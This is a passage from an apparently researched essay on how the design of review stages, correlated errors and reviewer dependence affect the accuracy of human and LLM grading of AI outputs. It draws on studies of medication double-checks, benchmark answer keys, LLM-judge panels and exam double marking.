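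Yet the two groups uncovered about the same area of each board, roughly 90%, and took about the same time. The researchers suggest that students who worked after the robot looked at the boards without taking in what was there. If so, a reviewer could scroll through a whole answer at a normal speed, leave an activity log that looks fine, and still be rubber-stamping.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers report a significant difference, but their test statistic (*Z* = −1.83) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 on a two-sided test, above the usual limit of 0.05. Students also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, so the groups might have differed from the start. The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result just as well as trust in the robot. Students working alone had 24 defects to find in every 80 pictures, while students who checked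 pictures after the robot had gone through 240 without an unmarked defect. A person who checks grades after an excellent evaluator would also rarely see an error.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals, which have used double-checks for decades, provide evidence from real work. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to identify errors.

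The observers distinguished two kinds of double-check. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the medicine without hearing the first nurse's conclusion. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as what the dose should be. These correspond to blind and sighted review.

| Doses that required a double-check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
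| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A hospital that recorded only whether a second nurse took part would have reported over 93% compliance. The required checks did not clearly reduce errors. The odds ratio for an error was 0.89, where a value below 1 means fewer errors with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21 included 1. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand checks.

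For another 1,577 doses, the double-check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 26% of them. Errors were less common when they did (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Optional and required checks may have worked equally well, because the interval for required checks easily includes 0.71. The nurses who volunteered for extra checks may also have been more careful in general. These results therefore don't show that people are more likely to rubber-stamp a check when it is required.

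The study gives strong evidence that required double-checks are rarely independent. But it included only 36 independent checks, too few to show what such checks would achieve. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking, and only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

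### How many errors survive two checks

The earlier example of 1,000 graded chatbot answers, 100 of them graded wrongly, shows why the reviewers' independence matters. Suppose the checker and the approver would each miss half of the wrong grades, and neither ever changes a correct grade to a wrong one. The checker corrects 50 and passes on 50. If the approver's misses are independent of the checker's, the approver corrects half of the remaining errors and 25 are left. If the approver misses everything the checker missed, all 50 are left.

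*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) provides formulas for the cases in between, which engineers use to estimate how likely a second human failure is after a first. If *N* is the probability that the second person would fail when working independently, the handbook gives five possible values for the probability that they fail after the first person does.

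| Level of dependence | Probability that the second person also fails | Errors left if each person misses half | Errors left if each person misses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 25 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 26.3 | 1.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 28.6 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 37.5 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 50 | 10 |

All five formulas have the form

*k* + (1 − *k*) × *N*,

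with *k* equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to picture this is an approver who rubber-stamps a share *k* of the errors that the checker missed and examines the rest independently. Under high dependence, 25 of the 50 remaining errors go through unread. The approver examines the other 25 and misses half of them, so 37.5 survive on average.

Dependence can have other causes. An approver may read every answer and still miss the same errors as the checker because those errors are hard for anyone to spot. If both people would miss the same share of errors overall, *k* is the correlation between their misses, whatever the cause.

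The last column of the table shows that dependence between reviewers increases the number of surviving errors by a larger factor when the reviewers are good. High dependence leaves 1.5 times as many errors as independent review if each reviewer misses half of them, and 5.5 times as many if each misses a tenth. A team that estimates the number of surviving errors by multiplying two low miss rates together could therefore get a figure that is far too low.

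More errors survive if the checker and the approver each make less effort because they share the work. Suppose each catches 25% fewer errors, as in Cymek's 2018 study, so that each catches 37.5% instead of 50%. If their misses are unrelated, about 39 of 100 errors survive. If their misses are highly dependent, the approver misses 81% of the 62.5 errors the checker leaves, so about 51 survive, compared with 50 for one person working alone with full effort.

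The five levels are rough categories, and an analyst has to judge which one applies. Nobody has established which level is typical of people who review grades of AI outputs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed a more detailed model of how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. For a grading team, the older formulas are most useful for showing how much a plan relies on independence.

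### Errors that reviewers add

The example so far assumes that reviewers never change a right grade. Suppose the checker still corrects 50 of the 100 wrong grades but also overturns 5% of the 900 right ones. This creates 45 new errors, so 95 grades are wrong after the check, only five fewer than before. A manager who counted all 95 of the checker's changes as errors caught would greatly overestimate how much the review had helped.

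An approver with the same habits hardly improves on this. The approver corrects about 47 of the 95 wrong grades and spoils about 45 of the 905 right ones, which leaves about 93 wrong. Adding more such reviewers wouldn't help much either. If each one corrects a share *c* of the wrong grades and overturns a share *s* of the right ones, independently of the others, the number of wrong grades approaches

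1,000 × *s* / (*c* + *s*).

| Right grades that each reviewer overturns | Wrong after the checker | Wrong after the approver | Wrong after very many reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 1% | 59 | 39 | 20 |
| 5% | 95 | 93 | 91 |
| 10% | 140 | 156 | 167 |

In each row, reviewers correct half of the wrong grades they see. When they also overturn 10% of the correct grades, each stage makes the grades worse.

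The problem is greater when errors are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 grades are wrong, a checker who corrects half of them and overturns 5% of the right ones fixes 10 errors and introduces 49, leaving 59 wrong grades. A checker who approved everything unread would have left 20. Rubber-stamping therefore produces more accurate grades here than an honest but imprecise review, although the team is paying for checks that nobody does.

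These totals treat every wrong grade as equally harmful. A team might accept failing 49 harmless answers to catch 10 dangerous ones, but it would need to count the two kinds of error separately.

In Cymek's 2024 study, wrong changes were a minor problem. With blind searching, a pair found about 11 more of the 36 targets than one person did and made only 1.4 more false alarms. Second inspectors who could see earlier marks made the fewest false alarms, averaging 0.4 compared with 3.8 for first inspectors. However, the earlier marks, supposedly a colleague's, were never false, so the experiment couldn't test whether second inspectors would have removed a false one. Wrong changes are probably more common in grading, where a reviewer may have to decide whether a medical answer was cautious enough, which is less clear-cut than telling an E from an F once someone has found it.

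### The answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a prominent AI benchmark, shows how errors can survive several rounds of expert review. It contains 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. Each question has a reference answer, which software can use to grade a model's answer. If the reference answer is wrong, every model that answers the question correctly is marked wrong.

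The organisers first tested each submitted question on leading language models and rejected those the models could answer. Several graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback on each remaining question, and an organiser and an expert reviewer decided whether to approve it. After releasing the benchmark, the organisers invited the public to report problems.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

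A contradicted answer isn't always wrong, because published papers can be mistaken or disagree with one another. The organisers later checked a health-focused subset themselves and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% with a different way of counting disagreements. Neither check covered mathematics or the humanities, where the error rate may be quite different. But even 18% is a lot for an answer key that had passed through several rounds of review.

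The reviewers' instructions explain much of this. According to FutureHouse, reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of the reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. For a specialist chemistry or biology question, five minutes may not be enough to find the relevant papers, let alone read them. The reviewers were mainly judging whether a question was good enough and met the submission criteria.

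By the definition used here, a reviewer who approved an answer under that rule could be rubber-stamping its accuracy, even if they worked hard and followed the instructions exactly. More reviewers with the same five-minute limit would probably have missed many of the same errors. The review's design was at fault because it made nobody responsible for the slow work of confirming the answers. This kind of gap is common. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that authors often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, what evidence they use, and what authority they have to overrule.

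The rule for selecting questions probably made the reviewers' task harder. Suppose that writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and that a model answers 80% correctly. The model's answer matches the key on 760 of the 950 questions with a correct key, and the organisers reject those as too easy. Its answer almost never matches a wrong key, so nearly all of the 50 questions with a wrong key remain. The reviewers then receive about 240 questions, of which about 21% have a wrong key, compared with 5% of those submitted.

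## Shared error among graders who work separately

Blind review protects graders from anchoring and deference, but it doesn't stop them from being wrong on the same outputs, a tendency called shared error. For example, the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam all worked under the same five-minute limit, so several of them could have missed the same wrong answer without conferring.

An error here is the difference between a grade and the grade that a full investigation would give. Measuring error from the true score would miss any mistake that all graders make, because the true score includes that mistake.

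### Why separate graders make the same mistake

If a rubric for medical answers has no criterion for whether a dose suits the patient's age, every grader who follows it will pass an answer that recommends an adult dose for a child. More careful graders won't help much, since they follow the rubric more closely.

Training can have a similar effect. *Max-MIG* (2019), a paper on learning from labels of uneven quality, gives the example of junior experts who make highly correlated mistakes because they all took advice from the same senior. The paper assumes this correlation and does not measure it, but a grading team creates similar conditions when it teaches everyone with the same worked examples or shows everyone the same AI suggestion.

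Some wrong answers are also more convincing than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was attractive. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions, out of 198, on which four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. It counted four of the six as genuine shared errors and traced each to a common convention or rule of thumb, such as the same modelling assumption in a chemistry problem. Arithmetic slips would have produced different wrong answers. A fluent answer with a plausible citation may mislead human graders in the same way.

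Finally, some outputs are harder to grade than others. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) notes that differences in difficulty alone create some correlation between workers' errors. Two graders with different training and habits will still both make more mistakes on the hard answers.

### How much error averaging leaves

Suppose *k* graders score the same answers, each grader's errors have a variance of σ², and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors has *k* terms of σ², one for each grader, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *k*² gives the error variance of the average grade:

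σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*].

More graders shrink the second part, but the first part, ρσ², stays however many there are.

The average of *n* independent graders would have an error variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of graders:

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

If the correlation between graders' errors, ρ, is 0.4, three graders count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.4), or about 1.67, independent graders. As more graders are added, this figure approaches 1/ρ, so such a group can never count as more than 2.5 independent graders.

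| Graders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 2.78 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 3.57 | 2.17 |
| Very many | No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.50 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that consulting several experts or other sources whose errors are related is worth consulting a smaller number of independent ones. They described the upper limits on that smaller number as "remarkably low". The value of each further source can also fall quickly. In the table's last column, going from three graders to five adds only the equivalent of a quarter of an independent grader.

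Under the formula, training can make each grader more accurate but their average less accurate, if it also makes their errors more correlated. Suppose untrained graders have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, and training lowers the variance to 0.6 but raises the correlation to 0.5. With three graders, the error variance of the average is 0.40 either way. With ten, it is 0.19 for the untrained graders and 0.33 for the trained ones. These figures are invented, and real training may reduce both kinds of error, but a team that tests its training only on individual graders wouldn't notice if the average got worse.

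The effective number also misses any error that is the same on every output, such as Ben's severity in the earlier example.

### Correlated grades and correlated errors

Good graders' grades should correlate, because they reflect the same real differences between answers. The harm comes from correlated errors. If the right grades have a variance of *V* and errors are unrelated to them, two graders' grades correlate at

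(*V* + ρσ²) / (*V* + σ²).

Suppose *V* is 1. One team has an error variance of 0.43 and no shared error, and another has an error variance of 1 and a ρ of 0.4. In both teams, two graders' grades correlate at 0.70, but the average of three grades has an error variance of 0.14 in the first team and 0.60 in the second. The Spearman-Brown formula would give both averages the same reliability because it uses only the 0.70 correlation.

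Measuring ρ, the correlation between two graders' errors, requires a sample of outputs whose correct grades are known. For pass-or-fail grades, the analyst records a 1 for each wrong grade and a 0 for each right one, then correlates the two graders' lists. When two graders are each wrong on 20 of 100 outputs, independent errors would overlap on about four. If the errors instead overlap on ten, ρ is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38.

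### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for having several graders make a pass-or-fail decision goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote among an odd number of voters increases with that number and approaches 100%.

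Suppose graders are right 70% of the time on average. On 80% of answers, each grader has an 80% chance of being right. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because they contain a convincing invented citation, and each grader has only a 30% chance of being right on them. The graders never confer, and their mistakes on any given answer are unrelated.

| Graders voting | Majority right, errors independent | Majority right, some answers misleading |
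|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

In the last column, a large group is almost always right on the ordinary answers and almost always wrong on the misleading ones. Adding graders beyond 11 makes the result slightly worse, because a larger group is more consistently misled. The errors in this example have a correlation of only 0.19.

Difficulty alone wouldn't have this effect. If each grader had a 55% chance of being right on each difficult answer, errors would still be correlated, but the majority of a large enough group would almost certainly be right on every answer. The theorem's conclusion fails when most graders are wrong about particular answers.

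Shared error also makes unanimity weaker evidence that a grade is right. If nine graders make independent errors and are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous grades are right 99.95% of the time. With the misleading answers, that figure falls to 93%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a correct one, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) calls such errors high-consensus blind spots.

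### What panels of language models are worth

Most measurements of shared error concern models, because researchers can easily have many models grade thousands of items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLM judges from seven model families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct.

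The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them.

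Kohli found similar effective numbers, from 1.99 to 2.48, on two more sets of sentences and on a test where judges chose the better of two AI answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the original figure from 2.18 to 1.94. Judges from the same family were only slightly more alike than judges from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies. More elaborate ways of combining the votes didn't help much either.

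According to Kohli, shared difficulty explains only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. That figure has limited value because difficulty is measured by how much people disagreed about an item. A sentence that misleads most models could still count as easy because people agreed about it.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave five small open-weight models two prompts each, making ten judges that chose the better of two AI answers. On 1,133 pairs of answers, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

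| Panel | Average judge right | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Six strong models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

The researchers counted tied votes as wrong, which makes the ten small judges look worse than they should. Still, the panel with the lowest effective number made the best decisions. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. It describes how much averaging can reduce a group's error, and a group that makes few errors needs little reduction.

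*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models' errors are more correlated. This may be largely because correlation is a ratio of shared variance to total variance. For right-or-wrong grades, the total variance, σ², is roughly the fraction right times the fraction wrong. The shared part, ρσ², is about 0.04 for both the small judges and the three strong ones, while the individual part is about 0.19 for the small judges and 0.03 for the strong ones. By this rough measure, the strong models have about as much shared error as the small ones but much less individual error, so most of their remaining error is shared.

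Ignoring shared error can also change which chatbot appears to be better. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better answers. The difference was significant in 79% of the sets when the test treated every vote as separate evidence, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once.

An average correlation between votes can hide a group of judges who make the same errors. The researchers reversed the labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias (a preference for the answer in a particular position, first or second) already favoured the rejected answer. The majority became less reliable, but the correlation fell, and the effective number it implied rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

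In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement with 32 models on the same three collections of sentences Kohli had used. The 32 judges counted as 1.97 to 2.23. This is good evidence that adding models doesn't help much on such questions, but weak evidence about other tasks.

A panel can still be useful when its effective number of judges is low. In Scarinci, Negri and colleagues' *SynthAVE* (2026), seven models with three prompts each checked product details, such as whether a description supported the colour "silver". The errors of these 21 judges had a correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Its majority vote was still more accurate than any single judge. An expert audited 100 of the panel's unanimous verdicts and overturned none, although with a sample of that size the real error rate could still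 be about 3%. The audited verdicts also matched the labels that the products had been generated to fit, which was further evidence that the verdicts were correct.

On the legal benchmark, by contrast, a majority of the 15 models was right less often than the best model (84.3% of questions against 90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A careful reader can usually answer the question from the product description, so most mistakes there are probably lapses that other judges don't repeat. A legal question with an attractive wrong option is more like the Condorcet example with misleading answers.

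### How far people share errors

Kohli also gives effective numbers for people, of 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three sets of sentences, and concludes that the problem is specific to LLM judges. But these figures don't describe real panels, because Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item from the 100 that annotators had given, instead of following the same ten people across items. Two annotators with the same training or bad habit could therefore never show up as a correlated pair. The only correlation left comes from some items being harder for people in general.

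The standard was also the most common of those same 100 labels, so if an item misled most people, the few who got it right would have been marked wrong. Both features make people look more independent than a real panel might be. The difference between ten labels and nine judges matters much less, since nine labels would have counted as about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 independent ones.

Measurements that track individual people come mainly from other tasks. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) analysed an experiment in which ten people named the objects in distorted pictures after seeing each for a fifth of a second. They calculated kappa on whether each person was right or wrong, which equals the error correlation when two people are equally accurate. For pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the average between two people was 0.33. At that level, nine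 people would count as about 2.5 independent people, close to the figure for the nine LLM judges. The result shows that people who work alone can share a good deal of error, although naming distorted pictures at a glance is very different from grading a legal summary.

Later research on noisy photographs had similar results. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two image-recognition networks, and 0.4 between a person and a network. These correlations are for underlying confidence in each possible label, not right-or-wrong errors, so they shouldn't be used in the formula for the effective number. They suggest that a person and a machine can correct each other better than two people can. Language models may complement people less, because they learn from text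 people wrote and could pick up the same misconceptions.

AI models seem to share forecasting errors much more than people do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that three models' errors on 568 yes-or-no forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites earlier research that put the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. However, the two figures come from different studies with different questions. Some of the 0.77 also comes from unpredictable outcomes rather than poor judgement. If three forecasters all give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, they all have the same error, even if 60% was the best possible forecast.

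Among professional settings, breast screening comes closest to testing whether people who work separately make the same mistakes. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, single radiologists found 63.9% of cancers on average, and adding a second radiologist raised this to 68.6%. If the two had missed cancers independently, they would have found about 87%. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap, because the pairs decided by consensus, which can discard a correct suspicion, and some of the cancers may not have been visible on the scan.

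*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* describes a way to separate these cases. Two experienced radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 729 women with cancer. Two readers had each reported these scans as normal. The radiologists distinguished cancers that had been visible from those they couldn't reasonably see even when they knew the later diagnosis. Grading teams could draw a similar distinction. Graders who can't open a paywalled source will all pass a false claim about it, however attentive they are.

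Measured error correlations for people who grade AI outputs are hard to find. The evidence from people judging pictures and mammograms makes a correlation near zero unlikely, but it can't show whether three trained graders are equivalent to 2.5 independent graders or 1.5. The figures for LLM judges can't settle this either, because they vary widely with the models and the task.

### When the majority decides what is right

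All of these calculations require a right answer, and many studies use the answer most people gave. "Error" then arguably means only disagreement with the majority. If the models share a reasonable minority reading of a sentence, the calculation counts it as a shared mistake.

The objection partly applies to Kohli's figures, and Kohli acknowledges that the most common label may not be the correct one. On the 51 items that all nine judges got "wrong", an average of 35% of the annotators had given the same answer as the judges. On 22 of those items, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the supposedly right answer.

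Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67. In another test, where they chose between two AI answers and the labels didn't come from the same annotators, they counted as 1.99. A few random mistakes in the reference labels make little difference. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random, the error correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. Systematic mistakes could distort the correlation more.

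Li, Yu and Li avoid choosing one right label. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, they take that whole distribution as the target. They then ask how many randomly chosen people would reproduce it as closely as the 32 judges did. If *h* is the share of people who choose each label, the average squared error of *m* people's labels is

(1 − Σ*h*²) / *m*.

In this example, the expected error for *m* people is 0.54/*m*, which gives 0.27 for two people and 0.135 for four. By this measure, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.75 people, depending on the set of sentences. This approach suits questions on which people reasonably differ, such as whether a joke is offensive. It wouldn't suit a factual question, because a false belief held by 60% of people would be part of the target.

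A standard built from several models has the same weakness. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked LLM judges to identify the step at which an AI agent went wrong. The judges fell into two groups, one that tended to pick early steps and one that tended to pick late steps or find no mistake. A standard made by combining their votes would depend on how many judges came from each group.

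Checking only the disagreements can miss errors that graders share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 items on which the best models had disagreed with human annotators, and found that many of the disagreements were due to annotator mistakes. Correcting these would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. But the paper calls that conclusion premature, because nobody had checked the items on which the models and the annotators agreed, and they could both have been wrong on some of those.

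The majority's grade is a poor standard on matters of fact. Suppose 100 people grade the answer with the invented study, and only ten look the study up and find that it doesn't exist. If the majority's grade is the standard, those ten are counted as sharing an error, and the 90 who missed the invention are counted as correct.

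## Ways to arrange and audit the stages

Reorganising the reviewers affects how much random error the later stages remove and whether the team can find out how many mistakes are left, but it won't correct a mistake that all the reviewers make.

### A second blind grade

The simplest way to reduce random error is to have two people grade every output blind and average their grades. Some English exam boards did this in the 1960s and 1970s, and Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) covers the evidence from then and since.

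In the older studies, adding markers made marks much more reliable. In one from 1966, four teachers marked biology essays from 290 scripts. Individual teachers' marks correlated at 0.64 on average, and averages of two teachers' marks correlated at 0.84. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts only 0.78 for those averages, so some of the averages compared may have had a teacher in common. In a 1971 study, the second marker improved reliability the most, and the third and fourth brought smaller gains.

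Recent studies found much less benefit from double marking. In Fearnley's experiment, random pairing brought the marks of at most a quarter of the examiners significantly closer to the senior examiner's, and one examiner's marks moved further away. Another researcher analysed more than half a million marks from live exams in six subjects and found that double marking would barely improve students' chances of getting the right grade.

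Ofqual suggests that the exams themselves have changed. If modern questions leave less to the examiner's judgement, single marks are more reliable and a second mark removes less error. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, a second grader raises a reliability of 0.64 by 0.14 but one of 0.90 by only 0.05. It is probably the case that grading a chatbot's tone is more like marking a 1960s essay, while checking a dose against a reference is more like marking a modern short question.

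Averaging can also hide a dispute about standards. In the 1960s, Cox objected that multiple marking was just a way to get the same mark every time. Pilliner replied that this was true only if markers were very consistent individually but disagreed strongly with one another. That can happen when clinicians grade AI outputs. If one always fails answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor and another never fails answers for that reason, their average is stable but reflects neither standard. Meadows and Billington report a rule of thumb that a correlation below about 0.3 between examiners' marks suggests they are judging different things, and that double marking is most useful when the correlation is moderate.

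The main drawback of double marking is cost. English exam boards handled about 16 million scripts in the summer of 2012, and marking each one twice would have doubled what they paid examiners. Ofqual concluded that better questions and mark schemes would improve reliability more, at a fraction of the cost. For a team grading AI outputs, the equivalent is a clearer rubric.

Simple improvements need testing too. Meadows and Billington describe experiments in which some examiners discussed the mark scheme as equals, some had it explained by a senior examiner, and some had no meeting. Discussion as equals didn't make marking more reliable. In a comparison of example scripts, the group that received none marked most accurately. These examiners had marked related papers for 2 to 15 years, so new graders might benefit more.

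A team could also split the rubric and give each criterion to a different person. Exam boards that mark on screen can similarly send each question on a script to a different examiner, so that one examiner's severity doesn't affect the whole script. *Identifying Errant Markers* (Pinot de Moira, 2010) modelled this and found that it minimises the effect of differences in severity, although the benefit for a whole exam depends on how many questions it has. Splitting the rubric is practical for short chatbot answers, but with five criteria, five people would have to read a consulting report that one person reads now.

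### A private grade before the reveal

A checker can also grade the output blind, submit that grade, and only then see the earlier one and decide whether to change their mind. This keeps an independent opinion on record and still lets the checker learn from the evaluator's comments.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used this order at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labelled short texts by what they implied about the speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian. They saw a language model's output only after making their own judgement, a precaution based partly on the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. A senior expert then audited random items and reviewed selected disagreements between annotator and model, keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The project had no comparison group that saw the model's output first,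 so it doesn't show how much the precaution helped.

It does give a reason to reveal the model's output eventually. For most labels, the company's older annotations identified only about half of the texts that deserved the label, and the model found some that people overlooked. That share is probably too low, because the researchers deliberately chose about twice as many texts on which the model and the annotators disagreed as texts on which they agreed.

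With both of the checker's grades on record, a team can measure the pull of the earlier grade, *w*, on each answer, provided the earlier and private grades differ:

*w* = (final grade − private grade) / (earlier grade − private grade).

The number doesn't show whether the checker was persuaded or merely deferred, so it helps to ask the checker for a reason. The team can also review some of the changed grades to see whether the new grades are better.

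Seeing other grades can still influence the final grade of a reviewer who has already graded privately. This happened with the peer reviewers who changed their scores after seeing invented ones. Agreement statistics should therefore use only the private grades, and the software should prevent anyone from editing them later.

A private grade adds little work for checkers who would have regraded everything anyway, as the GCSE examiners did, but a lot for those who would only have confirmed grades. A team that doesn't have time for private grades on everything could require them for a random tenth of the queue.

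### Adjudicating disagreements

Two people can grade every answer blind, with a third grading only the answers on which they disagree. If grades are pass or fail and the third person also works blind, this gives the same results as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. If the first two graders are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 answers and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 180, so the team needs about 2,180 gradings instead of 3,000.

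The weakness is that nobody looks again at answers on which both graders made the same mistake.

| Two graders, each wrong on 100 of 1,000 answers | Unrelated errors | Errors correlated at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements for the adjudicator | 180 | 108 |
| Answers on which both are wrong | 10 | 46 |

When the graders' errors are correlated, the graders disagree less often and the adjudicator has less to do, so the process appears to work better. But even a perfect adjudicator would leave 46 wrong grades instead of 10. The same applies if one of the two graders is a machine. Meadows and Billington describe a 2004 proposal to have a person and a computer program mark each script and to call in a second person only when the two marks differ. This is easy to do today with an LLM judge.

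An adjudicator also has to produce a single grade, which may hide a reasonable difference of opinion. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI systems solve German legal cases, kept every grade instead. Three reviewers blindly graded each of 45 solutions, and the person who had written the task also graded each one, without blinding. Equal numbers of solutions came from language models, people, and people working with AI.

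The highest and lowest grades for the same solution differed by 23.9 points out of 100 on average. A spread that wide may be normal for the subject. Nagl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 23 graders marked 15 law exams and only 42% of the grades fell within a point of the exam's average on an 18-point scale. The BenGER reviewers' averaged grades still had a reliability of 0.84. If that figure refers to the average of three reviewers' grades, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.64 for one reviewer.

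The agreement statistics exclude the task writers' grades because task writers know the intended solution. Knowing it helps a grader spot a missed legal issue but could also make them too hard on a valid alternative, so it makes sense to record task writers' grades separately.

This design needs 180 reviews for 45 solutions, so using it for all of the project's more than 13,000 AI answers would cost too much. An LLM judge graded those answers, and the researchers used the human reviews to test the judge.

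### Sequential and parallel work

In sequential work, each person builds on the previous person's work, while in parallel work everyone starts from scratch. Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, compared the two with crowdworkers who wrote image descriptions, invented company names and transcribed blurry text. None of these tasks involved grading, but the results suggest when seeing earlier work helps.

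In the sequential condition, six people in turn improved a description of each of 30 images, and other workers voted on whether each new version was better. In the parallel condition, six people wrote separate descriptions of each image and voters chose the best. Raters gave the sequential descriptions an average of 7.9 out of 10 and the parallel ones 7.4. The sequential descriptions were also longer (336 characters compared with 241), and the difference in ratings disappeared once the researchers allowed for length. People spent about the same time on each description in both conditions.

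When people suggested company names, seeing earlier suggestions raised the average rating slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4, but people working alone produced the top-rated name for four of the six companies. In transcription, working in sequence did not lead to a statistically significant improvement, and earlier guesses sometimes misled later workers, especially when the guesses were wrong but made sense together.

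A team could have graders score an AI output separately and then pass a shared list of errors from one to the next. A list of errors resembles an image description, because each reader can add what the last one missed. The translators in the Google study did this when they revised one another's marks. An overall score is more like a transcription, where a plausible wrong answer can mislead the next person. These experiments did not test combining separate scores with a shared list.

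### Seeded errors

A team needs to check how well its chosen arrangement works. Audits mainly help find unreliable graders. Regrading 5% of approved grades can directly correct only about 5% of the errors, and Pinot de Moira likewise concludes that checking samples has little potential to improve marking directly.

English exam boards that mark on screen mix answers that already have an agreed mark into each examiner's ordinary work. Examiners who mark these answers badly have to stop until a senior examiner has given them feedback (Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2013, *A Review of Literature on Marking Reliability Research*). If they continue to mark a question inaccurately, someone else re-marks all the answers to it that they marked.

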